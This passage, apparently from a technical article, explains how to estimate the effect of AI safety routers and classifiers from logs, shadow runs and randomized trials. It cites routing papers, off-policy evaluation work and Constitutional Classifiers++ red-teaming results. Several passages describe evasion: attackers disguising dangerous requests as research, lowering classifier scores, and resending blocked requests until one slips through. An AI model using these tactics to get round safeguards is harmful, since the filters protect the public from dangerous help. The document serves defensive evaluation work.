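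The estimated effect can depend on whether changes are compared on an additive or a multiplicative scale. In the example, harm among released requests rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. If harm in the comparison group rose from 0.1% to 0.15%, subtracting that increase leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points. But if outside events multiplied every harm rate by 1.5, they explain the whole increase and the update had no effect. An analyst with data from many earlier weeks could check which scale described past changes better.

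### How users spoil a before-and-after comparison

Users respond to rule changes. People who had learned that Fable 5 would not answer biology questions may have stopped asking, then returned after the announcement. Suppose the 10,000 original requests still produce 20 harmful responses after the update, but 5,000 new requests produce another 20. The harm rate rises from 0.2% to 0.27%, even though the update did not change the rate for the original requests. If the new requests came mostly from doctors and students, the harm rate could instead fall, and the update would look safer than it was.

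Attackers may also respond to a rule change. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If a classifier allows more kinds of ordinary question, attackers have more ways to disguise a dangerous request, and they may need weeks to find one that works. A comparison of only the first few days would miss this, but a longer one would leave more time for other things to change.

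If the daily number of released requests jumps at the update, the people or their questions have probably changed. To reduce this problem, the analyst can compare only accounts that were active in both periods, and only within a few days of the update. If the new classifier went live before it was announced, the days in between are especially valuable because few users would have known about it. These restrictions leave fewer harmful responses to count.

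For some decisions, the company needs to account for the change in behaviour. In the example, the new requests, which Fable 5 might not have received under the old classifier, brought 20 more harmful responses. This doubled the total number of harmful responses, even though the effect per original request was zero. A company deciding whether to keep the new classifier should care about the total, but it would also want to know whether the people who sent the new requests would have received harmful answers elsewhere.

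### Usage limits as an instrument

Some requests go to a weaker model for reasons unrelated to safety. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, a mini version of each model handled remaining queries once a user reached a usage limit. The switch depended on how much someone had used the product, not on what they asked, so it is a candidate instrument. An instrument has to change which model answers, be unrelated to other causes of harm, and affect harm only through the choice of model.

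Heavy users reach the limit more often, so a simple comparison fails the second condition. Suppose heavy and light users each send 50,000 messages, with harm rates of 2% and 0.5% whichever model answers. Heavy users send 20,000 of their messages after reaching the limit, and light users never reach it. Messages after the limit have a harm rate of 2%, while the others average 1.06%. The mini model appears to nearly double the harm rate, even though it has no effect.

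A better comparison uses messages from the same users just before and just after they reach the limit. The message count then serves as the risk score, and the limit as the threshold. This removes lasting differences between heavy and light users, as well as the effects of anything that changes gradually as someone keeps chatting.

Users may still change their behavior in response to the limit. Suppose half of the heavy users' messages are routine, with a harm rate of 1%, and half are urgent, with a rate of 3%. If people postpone half of their routine messages once the mini model takes over, two-thirds of the remaining messages are urgent and the harm rate rises from 2% to 2.33%. People who know the limit is close may also save their last few messages for difficult questions. A sudden drop in messages after the limit would reveal that people are postponing them, and a change in topics might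 reveal that people are saving messages for difficult questions.

Unlike a risk threshold, the usage limit switches models for dangerous and harmless requests alike, so it could provide evidence about some requests far from the safeguard's margin. But requests that the safeguard already blocks or reroutes would get the same treatment before and after the limit, so the only dangerous requests in the comparison are those the classifier missed. The estimate also describes the mini model, and it applies to a safety fallback only if the fallback model responds to those requests in much the same way.

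## Can a new routing policy be valued from an old policy's logs?

The methods so far estimate the effect of an action, such as sending a request to the fallback model instead of the stronger one. A company that wants to redesign its router needs to know the new router's overall harm rate, but it has logs only from the old one. Estimating a new policy's performance from an old policy's logs is called off-policy evaluation.

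A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every request. Its value is the mean outcome if it handled all the traffic:

value of π = E[Y(π(X))]

Suppose a new router in the running example treats every high-risk request and no low-risk ones. The harm rate is 10% for treated high-risk requests and 1% for untreated low-risk ones, so the new router's value is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.90%. The table compares it with three other policies. The last column is for a company that considers 50 reroutes as bad as one harmful response, so it adds the number of harmful responses to the number of reroutes divided by 50.

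| Policy | Requests treated | Harm rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nothing | 0 | 2.90% | 2,900 |
| Old router | 12,500 | 2.07% | 2,323 |
| New router | 10,000 | 1.90% | 2,100 |
| Treat everything | 100,000 | 1.36% | 3,360 |

The average effect of treatment, −1.54 points, is the difference in harm rate between the first and last rows. It doesn't help the company choose between the two routers, which differ on only 6,500 requests. The new router would treat the 2,000 high-risk requests that the old one missed, preventing 200 harmful responses. It would also stop treating the 4,500 low-risk requests that the old one treated, adding 27 harmful responses. The net change is 173 fewer harmful responses.

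### Estimating the value of a policy

Computer scientists call this a contextual bandit problem. A system sees some context, chooses an action, and learns only that action's outcome. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) compares three ways to estimate a policy's value from such a log.

The direct method uses outcome regression to predict the results of the actions that the new policy would take. The outcome model may be accurate mainly on cases that aren't needed to evaluate the new policy. For example, a model of harm among untreated requests is trained mostly on ordinary traffic.

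Inverse weighting keeps only the requests for which the old router happened to take the new router's action:

value of π = mean of [1{T = π(X)} × Y / p(T | X)]

Here 1{T = π(X)} equals 1 if the two actions agree and 0 otherwise, and p(T | X) is the probability that the old router took the action it did. In the example, the actions agree on 8,000 high-risk requests, of which 800 ended in harm, and on 85,500 low-risk requests, of which 855 ended in harm. The estimate is (800/0.8 + 855/0.95)/100,000 = 1.90%.

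The doubly robust version applies the usual correction wherever the actions agree:

value of π = mean of [m(X) + 1{T = π(X)} × (Y − m(X)) / p(T | X)]

where m(X) is the predicted harm under the new router's action. With the earlier outcome model that ignores the text (6.54% for treated requests and 1.43% for the rest), the direct method gives 1.95%, which is nearly right only because the model's errors on high-risk and low-risk requests almost cancel. The correction is −0.05 points, which brings the estimate to 1.90%.

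Dudík, Langford and Li tested the three methods on nine classification datasets, which they turned into logs by revealing the result of one randomly chosen label per example. The direct method had by far the largest bias. Inverse weighting and the doubly robust method were unbiased because the probabilities were known, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. For a safeguard, this advantage may be small. In the running example, even a perfect outcome model reduces the standard error by less than 1%, because harm is rare and mostly unpredictable from the risk group.

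The estimate of 1.90% and the old router's own harm rate each have a standard error of about 0.05 points. The analyst can calculate the 0.17-point difference between them by subtracting each request's logged outcome from its weighted outcome and averaging the results. This average has a standard error of only about 0.02 points, because both rates come from the same requests and much of the noise cancels.

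*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) extends the formulas to new policies that choose actions at random and to old policies that changed while the log was being collected. If the old policy changed, the estimate needs the probability, at the time of each request, that the policy would choose the logged action. A provider that updates its router continuously should therefore record this probability with every decision. These estimators also assume that the new router would receive the same kinds of request as the old one, which may not be true if users adapt to the new router.

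### Learning a router from one answer per prompt

An analyst can also use the log to search for a good router. Earlier work on choosing between language models usually trained routers on datasets in which every model had answered every prompt. Such datasets are expensive to build and go out of date whenever a new model appears. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) instead trains a router on logs that contain one model's answer per prompt.

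Each row holds an embedding of the prompt, the model that answered, the quality of the answer and its cost. The utility of an answer is its quality minus λ times its cost, where a larger λ means that the user cares more about cost. The router, f, should minimize regret, which is the utility lost by not always choosing the best model:

regret = E[Y(best model for X) − Y(f(X))]

The log lacks the utilities of the models that didn't answer, so the method estimates them with the doubly robust formula. For each prompt, it predicts every model's utility, then adds a correction to the prediction for the model that answered. The correction is the prediction error divided by that model's estimated chance of being chosen.

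A neural network can't be trained to minimize regret directly, because its choice of model changes abruptly rather than smoothly. Tsiourvas and colleagues propose two alternatives. The first is to label each prompt with the model that has the highest estimated utility and train a classifier to predict that label. The second is to have the network assign each model a probability, and to minimize the gap between the highest estimated utility and the average utility under those probabilities.

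The first substitute can fail even when the predicted utilities and the old router's choice probabilities are exactly right. Suppose model A answers 60% of similar prompts correctly and model B answers 90%, but the old router chose A 90% of the time. When the router chose A and A answered correctly, A's estimated utility is 0.6 + 0.4/0.9 = 1.04, which exceeds B's predicted 0.9, so the prompt is labeled A. Overall, 55% of the prompts get that label, and the classifier learns to choose the worse model. The second substitute avoids this because it averages the estimated utilities over similar prompts before choosing a model.

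The tests used the benchmarks RouterBench (11 models) and SPROUT (13 models and 44,241 prompts). The table shows average utility over ten trials with BERT embeddings. The first row is for a router trained on every model's answers, and the second is for a standard method that ignores how the old policy chose models.

| Method | SPROUT, λ = 0 | SPROUT, λ = 500 | RouterBench, λ = 0 | RouterBench, λ = 500 |
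|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers available | 85.99 | 66.97 | 78.07 | 58.92 |
| No adjustment | 66.88 | 54.08 | 66.46 | 53.85 |
| Separate outcome model for each language model | 83.34 | 63.19 | 75.08 | 56.79 |
| Regret, first substitute | 84.20 | 64.03 | 76.30 | 58.07 |
| Regret, second substitute | 84.97 | 65.51 | 77.82 | 56.48 |

Most of the gain over the unadjusted method comes from fitting a separate outcome model for each language model. Minimizing regret usually adds one to three points, but on RouterBench at λ = 1,000, the second substitute scored 47.64 and the separate outcome models scored 50.18. With embeddings from a small Llama model, a nearest-neighbour method beat both substitutes on RouterBench at most values of λ.

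Some of the winning routers may have done little routing. On SPROUT, the second substitute's utility at λ = 200 and λ = 300 was identical to two decimal places in all ten trials, although each trial used a different simulated log, probably because it sent every prompt to the same model. The paper also measures the area under each method's curve of accuracy against cost. On SPROUT, this area is 0.33 for the second substitute and 0.17 for the router trained on all answers, even though the latter had higher utility at every λ. The area therefore probably depends on the range of costs that a curve covers as well as on how good the routing is.

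### Do the assumptions fit a safety router?

Tsiourvas and colleagues assume unconfoundedness given the embedding, but their simulated logs violate it. For each prompt, they chose a model with probability proportional to e raised to that model's accuracy on that prompt. A model that would answer correctly was therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that would not, and the embedding can't fully predict which models would answer correctly.

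As a result, models look better in the log than they are. If a model answers half of a set of similar prompts correctly, about 70% of its logged answers to them would be correct. For a model with 90% accuracy, the figure would be about 96%. The better model still scores higher, so a router can learn to make good choices from such a log even though its estimates of quality are too high. Good routing on these benchmarks is therefore no evidence that the method can estimate a harm rate. In a safeguard's log, account trust signals or the user's own choice of model could violate the assumption in ways that change the ranking.

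They also assume support, which is overlap for several models and means that each model has some chance of answering every prompt. The simulation guarantees this because each model's chance is always at least about 3%. A safety router that never sends certain prompts to the stronger model breaks the assumption, and the software would probably not report a problem. It would estimate a small positive probability that the stronger model answers those prompts and, with no answers from that model to correct its prediction, would use the prediction uncorrected.

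### When the old router never took the new action

As in an earlier example, suppose the old router treats all 10,000 high-risk requests and 10% of them end in harm. The company considers a looser router that would treat 9,000 of them, send the other 1,000 to the stronger model, and leave low-risk requests alone. If 20% of the 1,000 released requests would end in harm, the looser router would have 900 harms among treated requests, 200 among released requests, and 900 among low-risk requests. Its true harm rate would be 2,000/100,000 = 2.00%.

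Inverse weighting gives 1.80%. The log has no untreated high-risk requests, so the 1,000 released ones add nothing to the total, as if the stronger model had answered them all harmlessly. More data would not remove this bias. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that its size is always the expected outcome on the actions that the old policy never took, which here is 1% × 20% = 0.2 percentage points.

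The estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of how to score responses. If the analyst scores harmless responses as 1 and harmful ones as 0, the missing requests count as harmful, and the estimated harm rate becomes 2.80%. In one experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues, ordinary inverse weighting did much worse when they shifted the rewards from a 0-to-1 scale to a −1-to-0 scale.

Searching for the best policy makes the problem more dangerous. In this log, the inverse-weighting estimate of the harm rate with the router switched off is 0.90%, because it counts only the low-risk requests, while the true rate is 2.90%. A company that picked the policy with the lowest estimated harm rate would remove its safeguard.

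The average of the weights 1{T = π(X)}/p(T | X) can reveal the gap. If the log covers everything the new policy would do, the average is 1, apart from sampling noise. For the looser router it is 0.99, so 1% of traffic would go to actions missing from the log. Sachdeva and colleagues call this share the support divergence. Computing the weights requires the old router's true probabilities, which is another reason to record them.

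Once the analyst knows about the gap, there are several ways to handle it:

- **Restrict the actions.** The new router may take only actions that the old one sometimes took for that kind of request. The estimate is then unbiased, but a restriction that the old router always applied can never be lifted. The new system also has to run the old router on every request to find out what it may do.
- **Extrapolate.** The analyst can fill in the missing outcomes with an outcome model. Doubly robust estimation does this automatically, and has no protection if the model is wrong. In the earlier example, two models that fitted the log perfectly predicted harm rates of 10.6% and 25% for untreated high-risk requests. They would put the looser router's harm rate at 1.91% and 2.05%.
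- **Assume the worst.** Counting every missing outcome as harmful gives 2.80%. Together with the 1.80% from counting them all as harmless, this gives no-assumption bounds.
- **Restrict the policy.** The company can consider only routers that send at most a chosen share of traffic to untried actions. With a limit of 1%, the missing outcomes can change the harm rate by at most one point.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared these approaches on image classification and credit-card fraud data. Restricting the actions did poorly, apparently because it often ruled out the best one. Doubly robust estimation and restricting the policy both did well. But doubly robust estimation became much less accurate when the outcome model was given only some of the input features. Restricting the policy was unaffected because it uses no outcome model. They therefore recommend restricting the policy, especially when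 the outcome model may be wrong.

This advice suits film recommendations better than safeguards. Even a limit of 1% of traffic would let a router send 1,000 of the most dangerous requests in the example to the stronger model. The bounds are more informative for a safety team because they show how much the conclusion depends on requests that nobody has tested.

### When a good average hides severe harm

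A policy's value is an average, so even a perfect estimate of it can hide rare, serious harms. Suppose the company scores answers from 0 to 100, and the stronger model would improve 990 of the 1,000 released answers by 10 points each. In the other ten cases, it would give dangerous instructions, lowering each score by 80 points. Average quality would still rise by 9.1 points, so the looser router would look like a success despite the ten dangerous answers.

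A much larger penalty for dangerous answers would change the verdict, but the result would then depend on ten requests. If graders label a random 5% of the 1,000 answers, they have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten. Reporting severe harm separately and setting a limit for it is better than combining it with quality in a single score.

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) presents a method that limits the probability that a policy intervenes on someone and leaves that person worse off than no intervention would have. In its example, an intervention helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The intervention improves the average outcome, but a decision-maker might reasonably reject it because of the people it harms.

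For a router, the intervention could be releasing a request to the stronger model. Release harms a request if the stronger model's response is harmful and the fallback model's would not have been. No log shows both responses, so the method works with requests that release *might* have harmed:

1. Use part of the log to train outcome models, and rank requests by how safe release looks.
2. In another part, mark the released requests with harmful responses, because the fallback might have avoided the harm. Also mark the rerouted requests with harmless responses, because the stronger model might have caused harm. For each kind of request, keep only the group that gives the tighter limit. When harm is rare, this is usually the released group.
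3. For a new request, count the marked requests that looked at least as safe to release. Add 1, and divide by the number of requests kept in step 2 plus 1.
4. Release the new request if the result is at most α, the chosen limit.

The result in step 3 is a conformal p-value, which is small when few of the possibly harmed requests looked as safe as the new one. In the running example, with α = 1%, a version that releases as many requests as possible could release all 90,000 low-risk requests, of which at most 900 would be harmed. The limit would still allow 100 more harmed requests, so this version could also release 500 high-risk requests.

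A limit of 1% therefore allows up to 1,000 harmed requests in 100,000, which is far too many if the harm is severe. The p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of requests kept in step 2, so a limit of one in 100,000 would require about 100,000 such requests before the method released anything. The limit also applies to traffic as a whole, so it could hold even if one group of users suffers most of the harm. Jin and Egami describe an extension that sets a limit within a group.

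The strength of the guarantee depends on the data. If the logged decisions were randomized with known probabilities, the limit holds for a log of any size, even if the outcome models are poor. New requests must come from the same population as the logged ones, and the outcome must be a yes-or-no variable. The guarantee is "distribution-free" because it assumes no particular model of outcomes, but it doesn't cover attackers who change their requests after the new router launches.

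For an observational log, Jin and Egami prove only that the harm rate falls to the limit or below as the log grows. The proof assumes unconfoundedness, overlap, and an accurate model of either the propensity score or the outcomes. In simulations with a 5% limit, the harm rate stayed within the limit when at least one model was correct, but could exceed it moderately when both were wrong.

They also applied the method to a randomized study in which people talked with ChatGPT to reduce their belief in a conspiracy theory. The limit on harm was 2.5%. Among 667 people held out for testing, giving everyone the conversation had an estimated harm rate of 3.9%. The method selected 605 people, with an estimated harm rate of 2.5%. With this selection, 25.4% of people would have low belief afterwards, compared with 27.4% if everyone had the conversation and 10.0% if nobody did. The harm rates are cautious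 estimates with standard errors of about one point, so the test data alone can't show that giving everyone the conversation would have broken the limit.

A safety router with a fixed rule meets neither set of conditions, because its log has no randomization and no overlap. To use this method to decide which requests to release, the operator would first have to have the router send some requests to the stronger model at random and record the probabilities.

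## How much randomization is needed, and what can logs add to it?

If a provider exempts a few requests from its safeguard at random, it gets overlap and removes confounding, because the exemptions don't depend on anything about the requests. But some risky requests then go unprotected, so it matters how many exemptions the trial needs.

### The size of a trial

Suppose a provider takes requests that its router would normally treat and randomly sends half to the fallback model and half to the stronger one. By convention, a trial should have 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. This means that a real effect of the expected size would give a statistically significant result four times in five. The number of requests needed in each half, or arm, is roughly

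n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₀ are the harm rates with and without the router. The table applies this to the running example and adds a case with much rarer harm.

| Requests in the trial | Harm with the router | Harm without it | Requests per arm | Extra harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 10% | 20% | 196 | 20 |
| Everything the router would treat | 6.54% | 13.16% | 315 | 21 |
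| Low-risk | 0.4% | 1% | 3,027 | 18 |
| Rarer harm | 0.05% | 0.1% | 47,055 | 24 |

The second row estimates the effect on the treated, and it needs no embedding, propensity model or risk label. The last column is the number of harmful responses that the router would have prevented in the unprotected arm. That number stays close to 20 even though the trials differ in size by a factor of 240, because it depends mainly on the proportion of harm that the router prevents.

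The arms don't have to be equal. If the router keeps treating most of the example's 12,500 requests, withholding it from only 207 gives the same power and causes about 14 extra harmful responses. That is enough to show that the router works, but it measures the effect imprecisely, with a 95% interval of about 4.6 percentage points either side of −6.6. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side requires withholding the router from about 1,160 requests.

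In the running example's log, by contrast, the raw difference was +5.1 points, with a standard error of 0.22 points. With ten million requests, the standard error would fall to 0.02 points, but the estimate would still be +5.1. Adjustment helps only with recorded confounders, and Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018) point out in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* that bias from hidden ones can remain even with infinite data. In the earlier example where hostile intent was hidden, the adjusted estimate for high-risk requests was wrong by 6 points. A trial with 78 requests per arm would have a typical error of that size. If the bias were 1 point, a trial would need about 2,800 requests per arm to match the log, so a log with little bias can be more accurate than a small trial. But the analyst can't tell from the log how large its bias is.

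These figures assume that requests are independent. If the provider randomizes each request separately, a user can keep resending a blocked one, and with an exemption rate of 1.7%, they have about an even chance of getting through within forty attempts. Assigning whole accounts to an arm prevents this, and also works when a fallback lasts for the rest of a conversation. But outcomes from the same account tend to be similar, so the trial needs more requests. If each account sends ten and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, it needs 1.9 times as many, or about 600 per arm instead of 315.

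### When withholding the safeguard is unacceptable

Whether 20 extra harmful responses are acceptable depends on what they contain. For a router that catches mildly bad advice, they would probably do little harm compared with running a useless safeguard for years. For a filter that stops instructions for making a biological weapon, even one may be too many. A small trial would also provide little information about catastrophes, the outcome that matters most for such a filter. If none of 315 unprotected requests led to a catastrophe, the analyst could conclude only that the rate was probably below 1%.

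Randomizing distress routing raises another objection, since the people in the unprotected arm may be vulnerable and unaware that they are in a trial. The case for randomizing is stronger when nobody knows whether the safeguard helps. A provider launching a new router can switch it on for randomly chosen accounts first and for the rest a few weeks later. Nobody loses protection they already had, although some people get it later than they could have.

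Another option is to randomize only near the threshold. If the router normally acts above a score of 0.7, the provider could flip a coin to decide whether it acts on requests scoring between 0.65 and 0.75. Some requests below 0.7 would then gain protection, while some above it would lose it. With 1,000 requests in each arm and harm rates of 8% and 3%, the standard error of the estimated difference is 1.0 percentage point. Unlike a regression discontinuity design, this needs no fitted lines, and users who adjust their requests to score 0.69 don't bias it. But it also estimates the effect only for borderline requests.

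The provider can also leave every treated request alone and add protection to untreated ones at random. In the running example, the router would lower the harm rate among untreated requests from 1.43% to 0.62%. Rerouting about 740 of those 87,500 requests is enough to detect the difference with 80% power, though the rerouted requests get answers from a weaker model. Together, the experiment and the log identify the harm rate if the router treated everything, which is 1.36%. They do not identify the effect on the treated, which depends on what would have happened to treated requests without the router. Using the missed requests to estimate that outcome again requires assuming that the router's misses resemble its catches.

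### Replaying stored requests

A provider can find out how the stronger model would have answered a treated request by replaying it offline. Nobody receives the answer, so nobody is harmed. In the running example, replaying all 12,500 treated requests and grading the answers would give an estimated harm rate of 13.16% without the router, with a standard error of about 0.3 points. Both models answer the same requests, so there is no confounding to adjust for. Replay also doesn't require overlap, so it works even for the blatant requests that a fixed rule always treats.

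Replay requires everything the model would have read, including files, memory and search results, and the model version must still be available. The model may write a different answer each time, so a rare harmful answer can take many replays to appear. No user reads a replayed answer, so replay can't show what a user would have done with it.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, therefore separate generating the missing output from scoring it. Replay generates the output, and a good grader can score it if the outcome is the grader's verdict on the text, but scoring remains unsolved if the outcome is what happened to the user.

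### When a blocked request has no response to grade

A filter makes the scoring problem harder to avoid because blocked requests have no responses. Evaluators have to simulate those responses and use them to estimate how much harm the filter prevented, usually with a language model as the judge.

The judge's errors may depend on the same features as the flag. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests about exploits or pathogens, 100 of which would have led to harmful answers. The judge correctly labels 90% of harmful answers. It wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful on ordinary traffic, but 10% on the topics the filter blocks. It would therefore count 90 of the 100 harmful answers and 90 of the 900 harmless ones as harmful, giving a harm rate of 18% instead of 10%. The filter would appear to prevent almost twice as much harm as it does, and validating the judge on ordinary traffic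 would not reveal these extra errors.

The solution is to validate the judge on the blocked requests themselves. People label a random sample of the simulated answers, and the analyst subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from its average verdict over all the answers. This has the same form as the augmented estimator, with the judge as the outcome model and the sampling rate as a known propensity score. It removes the bias if the human labels are right, but a poor judge adds no precision. In this example, the judge errs on 10% of answers, and with 200 human labels the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 2.1 for the average of the labels alone. If the judge erred on 2% of answers, the corrected estimate's standard error would be about 1.0 point.

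Judge errors that differ between models matter for routers. Jin and Syrgkanis cite studies which found that the order and length of answers bias automatic judges, and that these judges favour their own text. The stronger model may write longer answers than the fallback model, and one of the two may also be the judge.

### What a shadow run measures

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow run at Anthropic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, which scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. The system targets jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse) on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. A linear probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and uses very little compute, checks every exchange. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and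 the system used a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to flag the exchange.

The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% reported for the first version of Constitutional Classifiers. That is a drop of 87%, but the drop is only about a third against the 0.073% refusal rate that the paper reports for its own implementation of the previous generation. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final system, 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost far more to run.

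A flag rate measures how often a filter would interrupt people, but it counts correct and mistaken flags together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it over all production traffic. The figure is still a valid upper limit on wrongful refusals, since flagged harmless requests can't outnumber all flagged requests. If half of the flags were correct, the rate of wrongful refusals would be half as high.

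The flag rate also contains no information about dangerous requests that the classifier missed. For those, Cunningham and colleagues relied on red-teaming, in which people try to break the system. In about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The previous generation had 13 in 695,000 attempts. If both systems were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, a split at least this favourable to the new system would still occur about 15% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the success rate of skilled people paid to find vulnerabilities can't be converted into a number of harmful responses in ordinary traffic.

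Language models also graded the answers. They wrote a rubric for each target question, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer. In separate tests on stored jailbreaks, an attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point while the model was writing. The paper acknowledges that this may undercount successful attacks. In a live product that streams its answers, the user may already have read something dangerous by the time the classifier acts.

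A shadow run flags requests without blocking them, so its log contains the unprotected model's answer to each flagged request, which a blocking filter's log lacks. If the provider grades these answers for harm, the negative of their harm rate is the effect the filter would have had on the requests it flagged. If an older safeguard is still active during the run, the requests it blocks have no answers, and the estimate covers only what the new filter would add.

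### Comparing with scores from before the launch

Stored shadow scores remain useful after the safeguard goes live because they let the analyst pool the periods before and after launch. A fixed rule treats every request above its threshold after launch and none before. The pooled data therefore contain both treated and untreated requests with the same score, which gives overlap even for the most blatant requests.

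Suppose that in the month before the launch the classifier scores 8,000 high-risk and 4,500 low-risk requests above the threshold, and 13.16% of the responses to them are harmful. After the router goes live, the number of high-risk requests falls to 6,000, perhaps because some users have given up, while the number of low-risk requests stays the same. Now 5.9% of the responses are harmful. The simple difference of −7.3 points mixes the router's effect with the change in traffic. Comparing requests with similar scores gives the correct effects of −10 points for high-risk requests and −0.6 for low-risk ones, if the scores separate the two groups well.

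This works only if requests with the same score and recorded features have the same average potential outcomes in both periods. A new version of the answering model would break that assumption. Attackers who learn to lower their scores would also break it, because the requests still above the threshold would then come from less skilled users. If the provider has retrained the classifier since the shadow run, it must rescore the old requests, which requires their full inputs. A provider that plans to launch a safeguard should therefore store inputs, scores and responses for at least a few weeks beforehand.

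### Combining a log, an experiment and a simulator

Replay supplies outputs, and a small experiment can supply the scores. Jin and Syrgkanis work out what the two can do together when users choose their own model. Their causal graph has five variables:

- X is the recorded context, such as the prompt.
- U is the user's hidden state, such as intent or skill.
- A is the model that answers.
- M is the output.
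- Y is the outcome.

U confounds the log because it affects both A and Y. In the graph, U has no effect on M once X and A are fixed, because a model's output depends only on its input. A affects Y only through M, because the user reacts to the text and not to the model that produced it.

The main theorem states that the simulator and the experiment are enough to find each model's value without the log:

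value of model a in context x = average of r(x, M) over outputs M that model a generates for x

where r(x, m) is the mean outcome in the experiment for context x and output m. An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Users ask for help with a piece of security software, and the outcome is whether they later misuse the answer. In replay, the stronger model produces working code 70% of the time and the fallback model 20%. In the experiment, misuse follows 30% of answers with working code and 5% of the others. The stronger model's misuse rate is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 5 = 22.5%, and the fallback model's is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10%, so rerouting prevents 12.5 points of misuse.

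In the log, hostile users choose the stronger model more often, so they are overrepresented among people who received working code. Misuse might follow 40% of answers with working code and 4% of the others. Scoring the same replayed outputs with these rates would give an effect of 18 points. Replay alone does not remove the confounding, because the confounding biases the scores.

The theorem needs five assumptions, and a safeguard can violate most of them:

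1. The experiment assigns models at random.
2. The simulator reproduces what the model would have written live, and the experiment contains the kinds of output that it generates. If the provider refuses to experiment on the most dangerous requests, there are no scores for the answers to them.
3. The same output has the same effect on the same kind of user in the log, in the experiment and after a change of policy.
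4. The user's hidden state does not affect the output except through the recorded context. This limits the result to a single exchange, because in a longer conversation the user's next message depends on intent and shapes the next answer.
5. The experiment's requests come from the same population as the traffic that the analyst wants to evaluate.

A notice that the model has changed would also violate the graph's assumptions, because it gives the user information that the answer does not. The analyst can fix this by treating the notice as part of the output.

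### What the log adds after that

The log can still make the scores more precise, because the experiment is small. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways to fit the scoring rule. In one of their tests, 20 systems summarized 48 news articles and a language model rated the summaries. They resampled these ratings to build logs of 2,000 or 20,000 rows and randomized experiments of 20 or 200 rows. Each method then recommended a system for new articles. Regret here is the quality lost through wrong recommendations. The last column shows how far each method's regret exceeded the lowest regret in the same setting, averaged over 48 settings.

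| Method | What it takes from the log | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Outcomes, pooled with the experiment's | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Outcomes, with no experiment | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Nothing | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | A first prediction, which the experiment corrects | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | A first prediction, with a pooled correction | 4.40 | 24.0% |
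| Representation-EXP | A compressed representation of the text | 5.62 | 77.6% |

CVCI (cross-validated causal inference) chooses how much weight to give the log by checking which weight best predicts held-out randomized results. It came first, but by small margins. With 20 randomized rows and one way of rating quality, EXP-Only's regret was 0.0170 in the runs with the smaller log and 0.0140 in those with the larger one. EXP-Only never uses the log, so that difference is presumably chance, and it is about as large as many of the gaps between methods. With 200 randomized rows, EXP-Only slightly beat every method that used the log.

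The same happened in a simulation where the true scores were known. With 20,000 logged rows and 100 randomized ones, EXP-Only had the lowest regret at all five nonzero levels of hidden confounding, and CVCI had the lowest when there was none. When only 20 rows were randomized, CVCI had the lowest regret at every level, so the log helped most when the experiment was very small.

OBS-Only, which trusts the confounded log completely, had the second-best regret on the news articles. But regret only measures whether a method picks a good system, and for a safeguard the size of the harm rate matters too. The methods ranked differently when judged by their error in estimating each system's average score. Of the four methods tested on this, Representation-EXP had the smallest error, although it was the worst at choosing a system. Its error was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.048 for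 OBS-Only and CVCI and 0.084 for EXP-Only.

Adding a doubly robust correction reduced OBS-Only's error to 0.039 but roughly doubled EXP-Only's, to 0.161. The experiment divided its rows among 20 systems, so each correction had a weight of 20, and with 100 rows each system had about five. A router trial has two arms and weights of about 2, so the correction should be much more stable there.

A second test used software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and patches written by coding agents. When the outcome depended on a patch's size and focus, Representation-EXP was among the best methods, because its representation recorded those qualities. When the outcome depended on whether the patch fixed the bug, methods that used logged outcomes did better. As with representations for adjustment, the representation worked only if it kept the information that the outcome depended on. Jin and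 Syrgkanis caution that their logs and experiments are both artificial, and that choosing a method for a real product would still require a live randomized trial.

### Correcting the log where the experiment didn't reach

A provider may be willing to randomize moderately risky requests but not the most dangerous ones. The method of Kallus and colleagues, which inspired the Grounded estimator, is designed for an experiment that covers only part of the population. It has three steps:

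1. Estimate the effect for each kind of request from the log as if there were no hidden confounding. Call this ω(x).
2. In the experiment, find how far ω(x) is from the true effect, and fit a simple function η(x), such as a straight line, to the difference.
3. Estimate the effect everywhere as ω(x) + η(x), including where there was no experiment.

The effect can be a complicated function of the request as long as the bias is a simple one. Assuming a simple bias is weaker than assuming unconfoundedness, because if there is no hidden confounding, the correction is zero, which a straight line can represent.

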